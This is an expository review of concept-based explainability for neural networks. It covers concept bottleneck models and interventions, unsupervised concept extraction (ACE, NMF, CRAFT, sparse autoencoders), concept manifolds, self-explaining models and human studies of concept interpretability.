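# Black-Box Concept Learning: The Promises and Pitfalls of Learned Concept Spaces

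## What is a learned concept, and what is it meant to offer?

Concept-based explanation is machine learning research that describes neural networks through properties people recognise, such as stripes on an animal, the colour of a bird's wing or a tremor in a hand. A neural network turns an input (the pixels of a photograph, say) into an output (the word "zebra") by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activation for that input. A layer with 500 units produces 500 numbers, which give each photograph a position in a 500-dimensional space. Anyone with access to the network can print these numbers, but few of them mean anything to a reader. Researchers call such a network a black box because nobody can tell from the numbers how it got from the input to the output.

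For some years the usual explanation of an image classifier was a saliency map, which marks each pixel by how much a small change in it would change the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether such maps give people the information they need. They trained classifiers on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the classifiers on pictures without captions to learn whether each one relied on the object or the caption. Finally, they showed saliency maps to 50 crowd workers and asked how much the object and the caption had mattered. The workers were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and were about as often "very confident" when wrong as when right. Because they saw only saliency maps, the result is stronger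 evidence against pixel-based explanations than for concept-based ones.

The proposed remedy is to explain networks in the terms people use to reason. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) loosely defines a concept as a vector that stands for the activations of all the inputs that have some property. To find one for "striped", an analyst can collect photographs of striped things and random other photographs, run both through the network, and look for the direction in activation space that best separates them. A new photograph's score for "striped" is how far its activations lie along that direction. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept more generally as any function from inputs to the interval from 0 to 1, where 0 means absent, 1 means present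 and values between are graded. The function need not be one that a person could name. A learned concept is a direction, cluster or unit in the activations that somebody treats as such a function. The model's concept space is the whole set of learned concepts, used as coordinates for describing inputs.

### Two senses of the term

"Black-box concept learning" covers two different activities. The first studies a black box, a network already trained for another purpose. An algorithm searches the network's activations for recurring directions or clusters, without labels specifying what they should mean. People then look at the inputs that score highest on each one and try to find a word for it.

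Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, use the phrase differently. People choose the concepts beforehand and label examples of them, and a neural network learns to predict those labels before the model gives a final answer. Their example is diagnosing Parkinson's disease from raw accelerometer readings, which is easier to discuss if the model first estimates "increased tremors". The learning is "black-box" because, although people can read the list of concepts, the network that computes the tremor score from the readings is as opaque as any other.

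The practical difference is that extraction produces a score that is named afterwards, whereas the approach Mahinpei and colleagues studied starts with a name and tries to train a score to fit it. Some methods fall in between. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe networks that predict through a layer of concepts but learn those concepts from the final task alone, so users have to work out what each one means. Label-based methods have also moved away from hand annotation. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) traces this change from datasets with concept labels to methods that need only a few example images per concept, and then to lists of concepts that language models write.

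### The concept bottleneck model

The standard design for predicting through named concepts is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived in *Concept Bottleneck Models* from older work on face and animal recognition. A concept predictor $g$ maps an input $x$ to $k$ concept scores, and a label predictor $h$ maps those scores to the final label, so the prediction is $\hat{y} = h(g(x))$. (This notation follows Mahinpei and colleagues; Koh and colleagues write $f$ for the label predictor.) The model is called a bottleneck because the label predictor receives only the $k$ scores, not the input itself.

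The training data are triples: an input $x_i$, its true concept values $c_i$ and its true label $y_i$. Let $L_C$ measure the error on a concept and $L_Y$ the error on the label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the two halves. Independent training fits each half separately on true values:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_C\big(g_j(x_i);\, c_{ij}\big), \qquad \hat h = \arg\min_h \sum_i L_Y\big(h(c_i);\, y_i\big).$$

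The label predictor meets predicted concepts, with their mistakes, only once the model is in use. Sequential training keeps the same $\hat g$ but fits the label predictor on its output, which lets $\hat h$ adapt to those mistakes:

$$\hat h = \arg\min_h \sum_i L_Y\big(h(\hat g(x_i));\, y_i\big).$$

Joint training fits everything at once:

$$\hat g, \hat h = \arg\min_{g,h} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(h(g(x_i));\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i);\, c_{ij}\big) \Big].$$

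The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily joint training penalizes concept errors. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training, and the result is an ordinary network with one narrow layer. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, joint training becomes sequential training. At values in between, a concept score can move away from its label wherever that improves the final prediction.

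A hard concept score is a yes or no. A soft score is a real number expressing confidence that the concept is present, either a probability or a logit (the unbounded number that a sigmoid function squashes into a probability). Two photographs with soft scores of 0.55 and 0.98 for "black wing" get the same hard score, but the label predictor can use the difference between the soft ones. This is one source of leakage, which is information in a score beyond the true value of its concept. Most of these models still use soft scores because they make training easier.

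### From an X-ray to a grade

Koh and colleagues' main example is predicting a knee's Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's measure of osteoarthritis severity, here on a scale from 0 to 3. Their data come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have or are at risk of knee osteoarthritis, and include 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients. The ten concepts are findings that radiologists also record, such as narrowing of the joint space and bone spurs on the thigh bone or shin bone, with separate entries for the inner and outer sides of the knee.

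Suppose the concept predictor, an image network, reduces an X-ray to ten numbers, one of which indicates a marked bone spur on the inner side of the thigh bone. The label predictor, a much smaller network, takes the ten numbers and returns a grade close to 2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an artefact of the image. She changes that number to the value for "no spur", the label predictor runs again on the edited list, and the grade drops. This kind of edit is called an intervention, and it also provides a "what if" explanation by showing her how much of the predicted severity depended on the spur.

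Intervening on a yes-or-no concept takes more care when the label predictor takes logits as input, because a logit has no natural value for "true". Koh and colleagues' second task was to identify 200 bird species in photographs using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. They set an attribute's logit to the 95th percentile of its training values to mark it present, and to the 5th percentile to mark it absent. They also corrected related attributes together, because they assumed that a person asked about a wing would name its colour rather than answer separate questions about red, black and brown.

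Such an edit changes a number inside the model, not the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's swelling score can make its arthritis grade more accurate because swelling is evidence of arthritis, but reducing the swelling would not cure the patient. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) mentions a second kind of intervention, in which the user edits the input, for example by darkening faint spots in a picture of skin until the detector finds them. It measures the benefit of correcting concepts as the change in accuracy, with a cap on how many concepts the user may correct per case.

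### What the first experiments measured

The design is appealing because it promises a model that is nearly as accurate as a black box, gives its reasons in human terms, and lets people correct it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) lists much the same three properties as the ones the field still uses to judge these models. Koh and colleagues measured all three in 2020. In the results below, RMSE is root mean square error, and lower is better throughout.

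| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | Bird attributes (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard black box | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, where the joint and sequential models were slightly better than the black box and the sequential model matched it with about a quarter of the data. On the bird task, accuracy was 2.4 percentage points below the black box with joint training and more than six points below with the other two schemes. The knee task is a favourable case because radiologists assign the grade using the same findings that serve as concepts, so the concepts come close to defining the label.

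To test the promise of human terms, Koh and colleagues measured how well each model's scores matched the true concepts. An ordinary network has no concept scores, so they fitted linear probes, which predict each concept from a weighted sum of the network's activations. The bottleneck's scores were clearly more accurate. Its 3% error on bird attributes makes it look somewhat better than it is, because absent attributes outnumber present ones by roughly nine to one, and a detector that always answered "no" would be wrong only about a tenth of the time. The F1 score is a better guide because it leaves out correctly predicted absences, and it was 0.92 for the bottleneck and 0.77 for the probes.

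Replacing just two of the ten knee concepts with their true values cut the error on the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird classification also improved substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of attributes. Independently trained models gained most, which makes sense because their label predictors had learned from true concept values, the kind a correction supplies. Correction slightly increased the error of one comparison model, a joint knee model with $\lambda$ at 0.01 whose scores matched the true concepts less well.

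In these experiments, the researchers automatically fed in corrections from the dataset's own labels, with no radiologist or birdwatcher involved. Later work has kept finding gains under such conditions. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and from 76.46% to 83.16% on the birds. Corrections from live users have been less successful. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), they lowered accuracy in a study with experts and in a lay study with an accurate model, and helped or did no harm only when the model was inaccurate. People do seem more likely to intervene when the model has misread the concepts. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the odds that a participant intervened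 were about a fifth as high when the model had read the concepts correctly as when it had misread them (odds ratio 0.19). But participants intervened in only an estimated one in eight trials with misread concepts (fitted odds 0.14), so most errors went uncorrected.

### When the list of concepts is too short

All three promises assume that the concepts contain the information the task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this condition as $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$, which means that once the true concepts $C$ are known, the input $X$ holds almost no further information about the label $Y$. A concept set that fails this condition is incomplete, as when a model must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales.

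Mahinpei and colleagues built a small example that makes it easy to calculate how much accuracy is lost when a concept is left out. Three independent properties are each present half the time, and the label is "yes" if at least two of them are present. Someone who knows only two of the properties can determine the label when they agree, which happens half the time, but must guess when they differ. So the best possible accuracy is 75%, and an ordinary network trained on the true values of the two properties reached exactly that. A bottleneck model that uses those two concepts and scores above 75% must be getting information about the third in some other way.

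The loss can also be total. Yeh and colleagues define a completeness score as the accuracy above chance achievable from the concepts alone, divided by the full model's accuracy above chance. In their example, the label depends on whether the number of heads in a set of independent coin flips is odd or even. The score is 1 if the concepts include every flip, but 0 if even one is missing, because the remaining flips don't help predict the label.

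Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete outside the laboratory, since concept labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every property that a later task will need. This seems right, and even the knee data support it. Radiologists had recorded 18 findings besides the grade, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight of them, including cysts, because too few X-rays showed them for a network to learn. Adding a side channel that gives the label predictor direct access to the input can restore accuracy. However, a user who corrects the spur score can no longer be sure that the correction took effect, because the model may also be using the spur's appearance in the X-ray.

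### What a name adds

When somebody labels a direction in activation space "bone spur", they add a claim about the world outside the network. They claim that the direction's score follows one human concept, rising when a spur is present and staying the same when something else changes. The explanations and the corrections both depend on this claim. For example, a radiologist who overwrites the spur score assumes that it represented spurs.

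This claim can be tested. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* includes a control that shuffles which concept labels go with which scores, while keeping the number of positive concepts per image and the overall frequency of each concept the same. Shuffled corrections should also help if corrections work merely by raising some scores. The experiment indicates that the benefit instead depends on the match between names and scores. Koh and colleagues used the more common test, which measures accuracy on labelled examples the model has not seen. They caution that a model that has learned a coincidental pattern can still pass if the test examples share it.

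This could easily happen with the bird data Koh and colleagues used. The attribute labels were noisy, so they replaced each one with the majority label for the species. If most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. A network that recognised crows by the beak and then returned the standard list of crow attributes would score perfectly on "black wing" without using any pixels of the wing.

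## How can concepts be extracted from a network without labels?

Concept labels can be wrong, as some of the bird attributes were, and they cover only the properties that someone thought to write down. Unsupervised extraction needs no labels. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) describes it as mining concepts from a network's activations rather than testing for predefined ones. Most methods first find a set of concept vectors and then estimate how much each one affects the output, because a pattern can recur in the activations without affecting the output.

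### Clustering pieces of images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, an early method that explains one class at a time. They applied it to Inception-V3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. To explain the class "police van", ACE takes 50 photographs of police vans and cuts each into segments of neighbouring, similar pixels. It does this three times, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per photograph, so the pieces range from whole objects to patches of texture.

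ACE then enlarges each segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network and records its activation at one late layer. Segments that look alike to people tend to have activations that lie close together, so ACE groups them by distance using k-means clustering. K-means places a chosen number of centres among the activations and assigns each activation to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its assigned activations and repeats both steps until nothing changes. ACE drops segments far from their centre as outliers. For example, asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van and forms a tight cluster, while grass that appears in only one photograph does not.

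Finally, ACE scores each cluster with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues had developed for hand-picked concepts. Let $a(x)$ be the activation of image $x$ at the chosen layer, $f_k$ the network's score for class $k$, and $v$ the concept's direction. Kim and colleagues found $v$ by separating labelled examples from random images, but for ACE, Schwalbe takes it to be the cluster's centre. With $X_k$ as the set of images of class $k$, the score is

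$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : \nabla_a f_k(a(x)) \cdot v > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

The expression inside the braces tests whether a tiny step in the concept's direction would raise the class score. If it would do so for 45 of 50 images, the TCAV score is 0.9. As Yeh and colleagues explain, a concept counts as related to the class only if its TCAV score differs significantly from those of randomly chosen "concepts".

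For police vans, the tyres and the police logo mattered and the asphalt did not. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected. They also pasted examples of a class's four top concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. This is fairly direct evidence that the network uses the clusters, and it suggests that the arrangement of the parts matters little for those classes. Study participants also found the clusters coherent.

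The method has some weaknesses. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) object that a segment can belong to only one cluster, that the user has to choose the layer, and that discarding outliers may lose information. They add that gradients in large networks are noisy, which makes TCAV less reliable the further the chosen layer is from the output. TCAV also counts only whether the class score would rise, so a concept with a tiny effect on every image scores higher than one with a large effect on half of them.

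### Choosing concepts by what they predict

A set of concepts with high TCAV scores may still explain little of what a network does. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) therefore searched for concepts with a high completeness score, which measures how much of the model's accuracy the concepts alone can reproduce.

Their method divides each input into parts, such as image patches or runs of ten words, and gives each part $x_t$ an activation $\phi(x_t)$. A part's score for a concept is the inner product of $\phi(x_t)$ with the concept's unit vector $c_j$. Scores below a threshold become zero, because a low score only means that the concept is absent. A small network $g$ turns the scores $v_c(x)$ back into activations, and the remaining layers $h$ of the original network make a prediction from them. Training leaves the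 original network alone and adjusts only $g$ and the concept vectors:

$$\max_{c,\,g}\; \log P\big[h_y(g(v_c(x)))\big] + \frac{\lambda_1}{mK}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{p \in T_k}\phi(p)\cdot c_k - \frac{\lambda_2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j\neq k} c_j\cdot c_k .$$

The first term rewards concepts that preserve the correct prediction. The second pulls each of the $m$ concepts towards the set $T_k$ of its $K$ most similar parts, so that its examples resemble one another. The third pushes different concepts apart.

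In a test on artificial images with up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels, this method recovered all five. From the concepts' top examples, people could identify an average of 3.9 of the five with principal component analysis (PCA), 3.8 with plain K-means and 3.0 with ACE. The test suits this method, since the method's objective uses the network's predictions and only those five shapes affect the labels.

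To divide the credit among concepts, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Their ConceptSHAP score for concept $i$ is the average increase in completeness $\eta$ when $i$ joins a set $S$ of the other concepts:

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S\cup\{i\})-\eta(S)\big].$$

In the earlier odd-or-even example with just two coin flips, each flip raises completeness by 0 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added second, so each scores the average, ½. TCAV could miss both flips because it tests one direction at a time, and the effect of each flip reverses when the other changes.

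On IMDB film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, though their ConceptSHAP scores, which should add up to the same figure, add up to 0.90. One concept covered blunt criticism such as "worst" and "awful", and another covered milder negative phrasing. Appending five typical phrases from the blunt concept to every review lowered the average predicted rating from 0.52 to 0.10, while phrases from the milder one lowered it only to 0.36. Yet the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score (0.306 against 0.280), possibly because it helps with reviews that contain no blunt criticism. A concept can therefore change the output more than another does while contributing less to accuracy.

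### Splitting activations into parts

A patch of a photograph can show both a wheel and asphalt, and matrix factorisation can represent such mixtures of concepts. If the rows of a matrix $A$ are the activations of $n$ examples, factorisation approximates $A$ by a product $UV^\top$. The columns of $V$ are concept vectors, which together form the dictionary. Each row of $U$ contains the codes for one example, which are the amounts of each concept in it. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in $U$ or $V$, so concepts can only add to an activation and cannot cancel one another. It requires non-negative activations, such as those produced by the common ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero.

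Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, proposed one such method, ICE, to remedy ACE's shortcomings. They compared several kinds of factorisation and found that NMF was best both at approximating the original network and at producing concepts that people found meaningful. ICE factorises activations that still retain their position in the image. The *CRAFT* paper criticises this because grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom can be treated as two concepts.

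CRAFT avoids the problem by working on crops. It collects the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. It then takes random crops, averages each crop's activations over position and applies NMF. For a new image, it keeps the dictionary $V$ fixed and finds the non-negative codes that best reconstruct the image's activation. In one example, a network labelled an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT traced the error to two concepts that looked like "dirt" and "ski pants", which fits the training photographs of people clearing snow.

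A network's last layers tend to merge everything that belongs to one class, so a concept found there may mix several distinct ones. When that happens, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest codes for the concept and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

CRAFT also replaces TCAV with the total Sobol index. It multiplies each code by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, runs the remaining layers and records the output $Y$. The index for concept $i$ is

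$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the multipliers except the $i$-th. It measures how much the output still varies, on average, when only concept $i$ is free to change. Because the other concepts take many different values along the way, the index picks up interactions that a single gradient would miss. On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol index reduced the class score faster than removing them in order of TCAV.

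### One equation, different constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that these extraction methods solve the same problem,

$$\min_{U,V}\; \lVert A - UV^\top \rVert_F^2,$$

which means making the squared error of the approximation as small as possible. The methods differ in what they require of $U$ and $V$.

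| Method | Constraint | Resulting concepts |
|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | Each row of $U$ has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 | Typical examples, one per input |
| PCA | The columns of $V$ are perpendicular and have length 1 | Directions in which the data vary most |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | $U \geq 0$ and $V \geq 0$ | Parts that add up |
| Sparse autoencoder | A network computes $U$ from $A$, with at most $K$ non-zero codes per input | A few directions from a large set |

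The activations (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) show how much the non-negativity constraint matters. NMF with two concepts finds (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each activation's code is the same as the activation, and (2, 2) is an equal mixture of the two concepts. This pair is unique up to rescaling and swapping, because non-negative combinations of non-negative concepts can produce both (4, 0) and (0, 4) only if the concepts lie along the axes.

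K-means with three centres puts one centre on each point. This also gives zero error, but it makes the mixture a third concept, and the codes don't relate that concept to the other two. PCA usually subtracts the average first, which here is (2, 2). The resulting points, (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (0, 0), lie on one line, so PCA finds a single concept, "more of the first and less of the second", on which the mixture scores zero.

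All three descriptions fit the data perfectly, so an analyst cannot use reconstruction error to choose between them. Preferring NMF's answer requires the analyst to assume that concepts are parts that add up, which is often reasonable for photographs. PCA has a further problem when applied to a single class. If every dog photograph shows a dog's head, the head contributes no variance, and PCA may leave it out.

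The methods differ in how well they fit real activations. Fel and colleagues compared them on the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier. The relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means. The share of codes equal to zero was 0% for PCA, 44% for NMF and 95% for K-means. NMF was thus only slightly less accurate than PCA, and its codes are much easier to read. The methods also differ in how much their concepts change between subsets of the data.

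According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), concept bottleneck models, which use labels, describe activations in the same way as unlabelled methods. Their concept scores are non-negative in the standard designs, so both kinds of method describe activations by a cone, the set of points that non-negative amounts of the concept vectors can reach. Completeness-based discovery fits this description less well because it evaluates concepts by how well they preserve the network's predictions, not by how closely they reconstruct the activations.

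### Sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far usually find a few dozen concepts for one class. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for thousands at once and have become a standard tool for language models. They address the problem that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

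An SAE is a small network trained on another network's activations. In the notation of Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, an encoder turns an activation $e$ of length $p$ into a longer list of $m$ codes, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat e = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}.$$

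Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, and $b_{pre}$ is typically close to the centre of the data. The columns of $W_{dec}$, usually scaled to length 1, form the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\lVert e - \hat e\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,R(z),$$

where $R$ penalises codes that are not sparse. The original design uses the sum of the codes' absolute values. A later variant, TopK, keeps only the $K$ largest codes and sets the rest to zero.

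In the example with three activations, the point (2, 2) is reconstructed from the dictionary (1, 0) and (0, 1) with codes of 2 and 2, which add up to 4. If the dictionary also contains the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), a single code of 2.83 is enough. The penalty is therefore smaller when the mixture has its own direction, just as it had its own centre under K-means. So an SAE with spare directions in its dictionary can turn a common combination of concepts into a separate "concept", even if the network represents it as a combination.

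The justification for SAEs is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a network's activations are sums of many directions, each of which stands for one human-interpretable concept. Chiaburu and colleagues state the structural assumptions as three conditions. There are many more directions than dimensions ($m \gg p$), any two directions are nearly perpendicular ($|d_k^\top d_l| \leq \delta$), and only a few are active for any one input ($\lVert z\rVert_0 \leq K \ll m$). The first two are compatible because a 500-dimensional space can hold only 500 exactly perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones. The third keeps interference low, since a direction's small overlaps with others matter only when the others are active.

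The authors call these conditions "at most necessary but not sufficient". The loss doesn't measure whether people can understand the directions, so an SAE can satisfy all three conditions and still have directions that mean nothing to anyone. This seems right, and it applies equally to the other factorisations.

### Concepts that are not single directions

The days of the week form a cycle, and a temperature can take any value along a range. Concepts like these do not look like a direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) fed the language model Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one such property and plotted the model's activations at layer 19. Days lay on a loop, and colours lay on a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. The researchers call these curved, low-dimensional shapes manifolds, though they acknowledge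 that treating them as manifolds in the strict mathematical sense is a working assumption.

These shapes affect what the model does. When the researchers moved activations gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples, the probabilities of the relevant words changed smoothly. But they chose properties that vary continuously, so the experiment doesn't show what share of a model's concepts are curved.

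They generalise the linear hypothesis by writing an activation as a sum of points, one from each manifold that is active for the input:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i,$$

where $f_i$ places manifold $\mathcal{M}_i$ in activation space and the set $S$ is small. If every manifold is a ray (a half-line from the origin), this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

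An SAE can represent a loop in several ways. In the case called capture, a small fixed group of directions spans the plane of the loop, and their codes change smoothly as the input moves around it. In shattering, each direction responds to one stretch of the loop, so that, for example, one fires for Monday and another for Tuesday. Dilution falls between the two, with many overlapping directions and no small group that represents the whole loop.

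Because an SAE's codes cannot be negative, it needs at least three directions to reach every side of a loop around the origin. Three directions in one plane cannot all be nearly perpendicular to one another, so capturing the loop conflicts with the second of the three conditions above.

Bhalla and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when about four codes were active per input. The manifolds shattered with fewer active codes and became diluted with many more. They then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama's activations, with 64 to 256 active codes, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Averaged over manifolds and SAE designs, reconstruction kept improving as directions were added well beyond the number needed for capture, which indicates dilution. When the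 inputs were calendar years, most SAEs had some directions that fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, and others that followed the decade.

The geometry is still in the codes, but inspecting one direction at a time would not reveal it. The researchers recovered some of it by grouping directions that tend to be active together. They used an Ising model, a tool from physics, to estimate how strongly each pair of directions is linked after accounting for the activity of all the others. Links are positive between directions that span a shape together and negative between directions that cover different stretches of it. The procedure found temperature and colour again without labels, along with a shape nobody had looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Grouping directions by how closely they point the same way did not work, since directions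 for different parts of one shape need not be similar. The researchers consider their approach a workaround until there are methods designed to find shapes from the start.

### Networks that learn their own concepts

Self-explaining networks learn concepts while they learn the task, without concept labels, whereas the methods described so far explain a network after training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) lists concept-based designs as one of five families of self-interpretable models and gives the usual reason for building such models, that explanations added after training may not be faithful to the network. Yeh and colleagues point out that self-explaining networks need not assume that concepts are directions in some layer, but cannot explain a network that has already been trained.

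The best-known design is SENN, from *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) write that SENN learns concepts with an autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds the input, and also scores how relevant each concept is to each class. A successor, BotCL, adds an attention mechanism for scoring concepts and a loss term that encourages different classes to activate different concepts.

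De Santis and colleagues argue that one number per concept holds too little information, which costs accuracy when a model has only a few concepts. Their own model, LCBM, gives each concept both a yes-or-no score and a vector of further detail. If the concept is "vehicle", the vector might record its colour and size. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x \mid c)] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y \mid c)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(c \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(c)\big).$$

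The first term rewards concepts $c$ from which the model can rebuild the input $x$, and the second rewards those that predict the label $y$. The third keeps the inferred concepts $q(c \mid x)$, averaged over a batch of images, close to a prior $p(c)$, which sets how often each concept should be active. If this term were applied to each image separately, a target of 20% would push the model to give every concept a probability of 20% in every image, when it should give a few concepts probabilities near 1 and the rest probabilities near 0.

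On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes and only 30 concepts, LCBM's reconstruction error was 0.72, compared with 1.10 for SENN and 1.35 for BotCL. LCBM was also the most accurate of the concept-based models tested. But part of the gain comes from the detail vectors, which set the weight of each concept separately for every image, so a reader who sees only that "vehicle" is present does not see everything the model used. The authors describe the third term as promoting alignment with human concepts, but a rule about how often a concept is active cannot by itself make the concept familiar.

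### Bottlenecks without a list of concepts

Extracted concepts can also replace the hand-written list in a concept bottleneck model. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, note that a predefined list assumes the network already represents everything on it. Their alternative, UCBM, applies NMF to a trained network's activations and keeps the resulting dictionary fixed. For each input, it measures the cosine similarity between the activation and every concept vector, normalises the results into a list $s(x)$ and passes them through a gate:

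$$\pi(x) = \max(0,\; s(x) - o).$$

The learned offsets $o$ set weak similarities to zero. A linear classifier then predicts the label from the remaining similarities, with penalties that keep both its weights and the gate's output sparse. During training, the method randomly switches concepts off, because the classifier otherwise relied too heavily on a single concept.

| Dataset | Original network | UCBM | Label-free CBM | Concepts UCBM uses per image |
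|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.9% | 79.0% | 78.1% | 21 of 3,000 |
| Bird species | 76.7% | 74.6% | 74.4% | 81 of 200 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 53.7% | 50.9% | 50.7% | 51 of 1,825 |

Label-free CBM is a bottleneck model that starts from a predefined list of concepts and matches them to images with a vision-language model. UCBM outperforms it only slightly, and the two use different numbers of concepts. UCBM's larger advantage is that its explanations are shorter. It used an average of 21 concepts for each ImageNet picture, while Label-free CBM used 4,238, too many for anyone to read.

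But these concepts come without names, which makes them hard for people to correct. A radiologist can overwrite a score called "bone spur", but an unnamed score has no obvious true value for her to enter. De Santis and colleagues had no true values to supply for LCBM's concepts, so they flipped concept scores at random and checked whether accuracy fell. This tests whether the model uses its concepts, but not whether a person could improve its predictions. Naming each concept takes further work. For example, Schrodi and colleagues interpreted concept 1985 of their ImageNet model as the blade of a chainsaw. When they removed the blade from a photograph, the similarity to that concept dropped sharply.

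## Do people understand the concepts that come out?

Schrodi and colleagues read concept 1985 as a chainsaw blade, but other people may not find the same meaning in it. Studies with volunteers and experts test whether people understand such concepts, and they measure four things. A concept is coherent if the inputs that score highest on it look alike to people. It has a shared name if people who see those inputs separately describe them in the same words. It is predictable if people can tell how high new inputs will score on it. It is useful if knowing about it helps people with a task, such as anticipating the network's mistakes.

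A concept can have some of these properties without the others. In one model that De Santis and colleagues trained, the images that scored highest on a certain concept showed trucks, so most people would presumably have called it "truck". The concept was also active for a photograph of a turtle, which nobody relying on that name would have expected. The concept counted against the label "turtle", but the model still classified the photograph correctly.

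### Coherence

The usual test of coherence is intruder detection. Ghorbani and colleagues used it in 2019 to evaluate ACE, their clustering method. Participants saw six image segments, five from one concept and one from elsewhere, and had to pick the odd one out. About 30 people answered 15 questions on ACE's concepts and 15 on hand-labelled concepts. They were right 99% of the time for ACE and 97% for the hand-labelled concepts. Guessing would give 17%.

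Both scores are so close to 100% that the test can't show which set of concepts is better. The test also favors ACE, which is designed to group segments that look alike and discard outliers, so high coherence confirms that the clustering worked. Hand-labelled concepts don't have this advantage because they can cover things that look quite different.

De Santis and colleagues used a similar test to compare their LCBM with the earlier BotCL. Their 72 participants, mostly in their twenties, each answered 18 questions, half on each model. In some questions, they picked the intruder from five images. In others, they saw four images of a concept and chose which of several further images belonged with them. The wrong options came from the same model's other concepts. LCBM's largest advantage was 25% in finding the intruder and 64% in completing the set, but its typical advantage was smaller.

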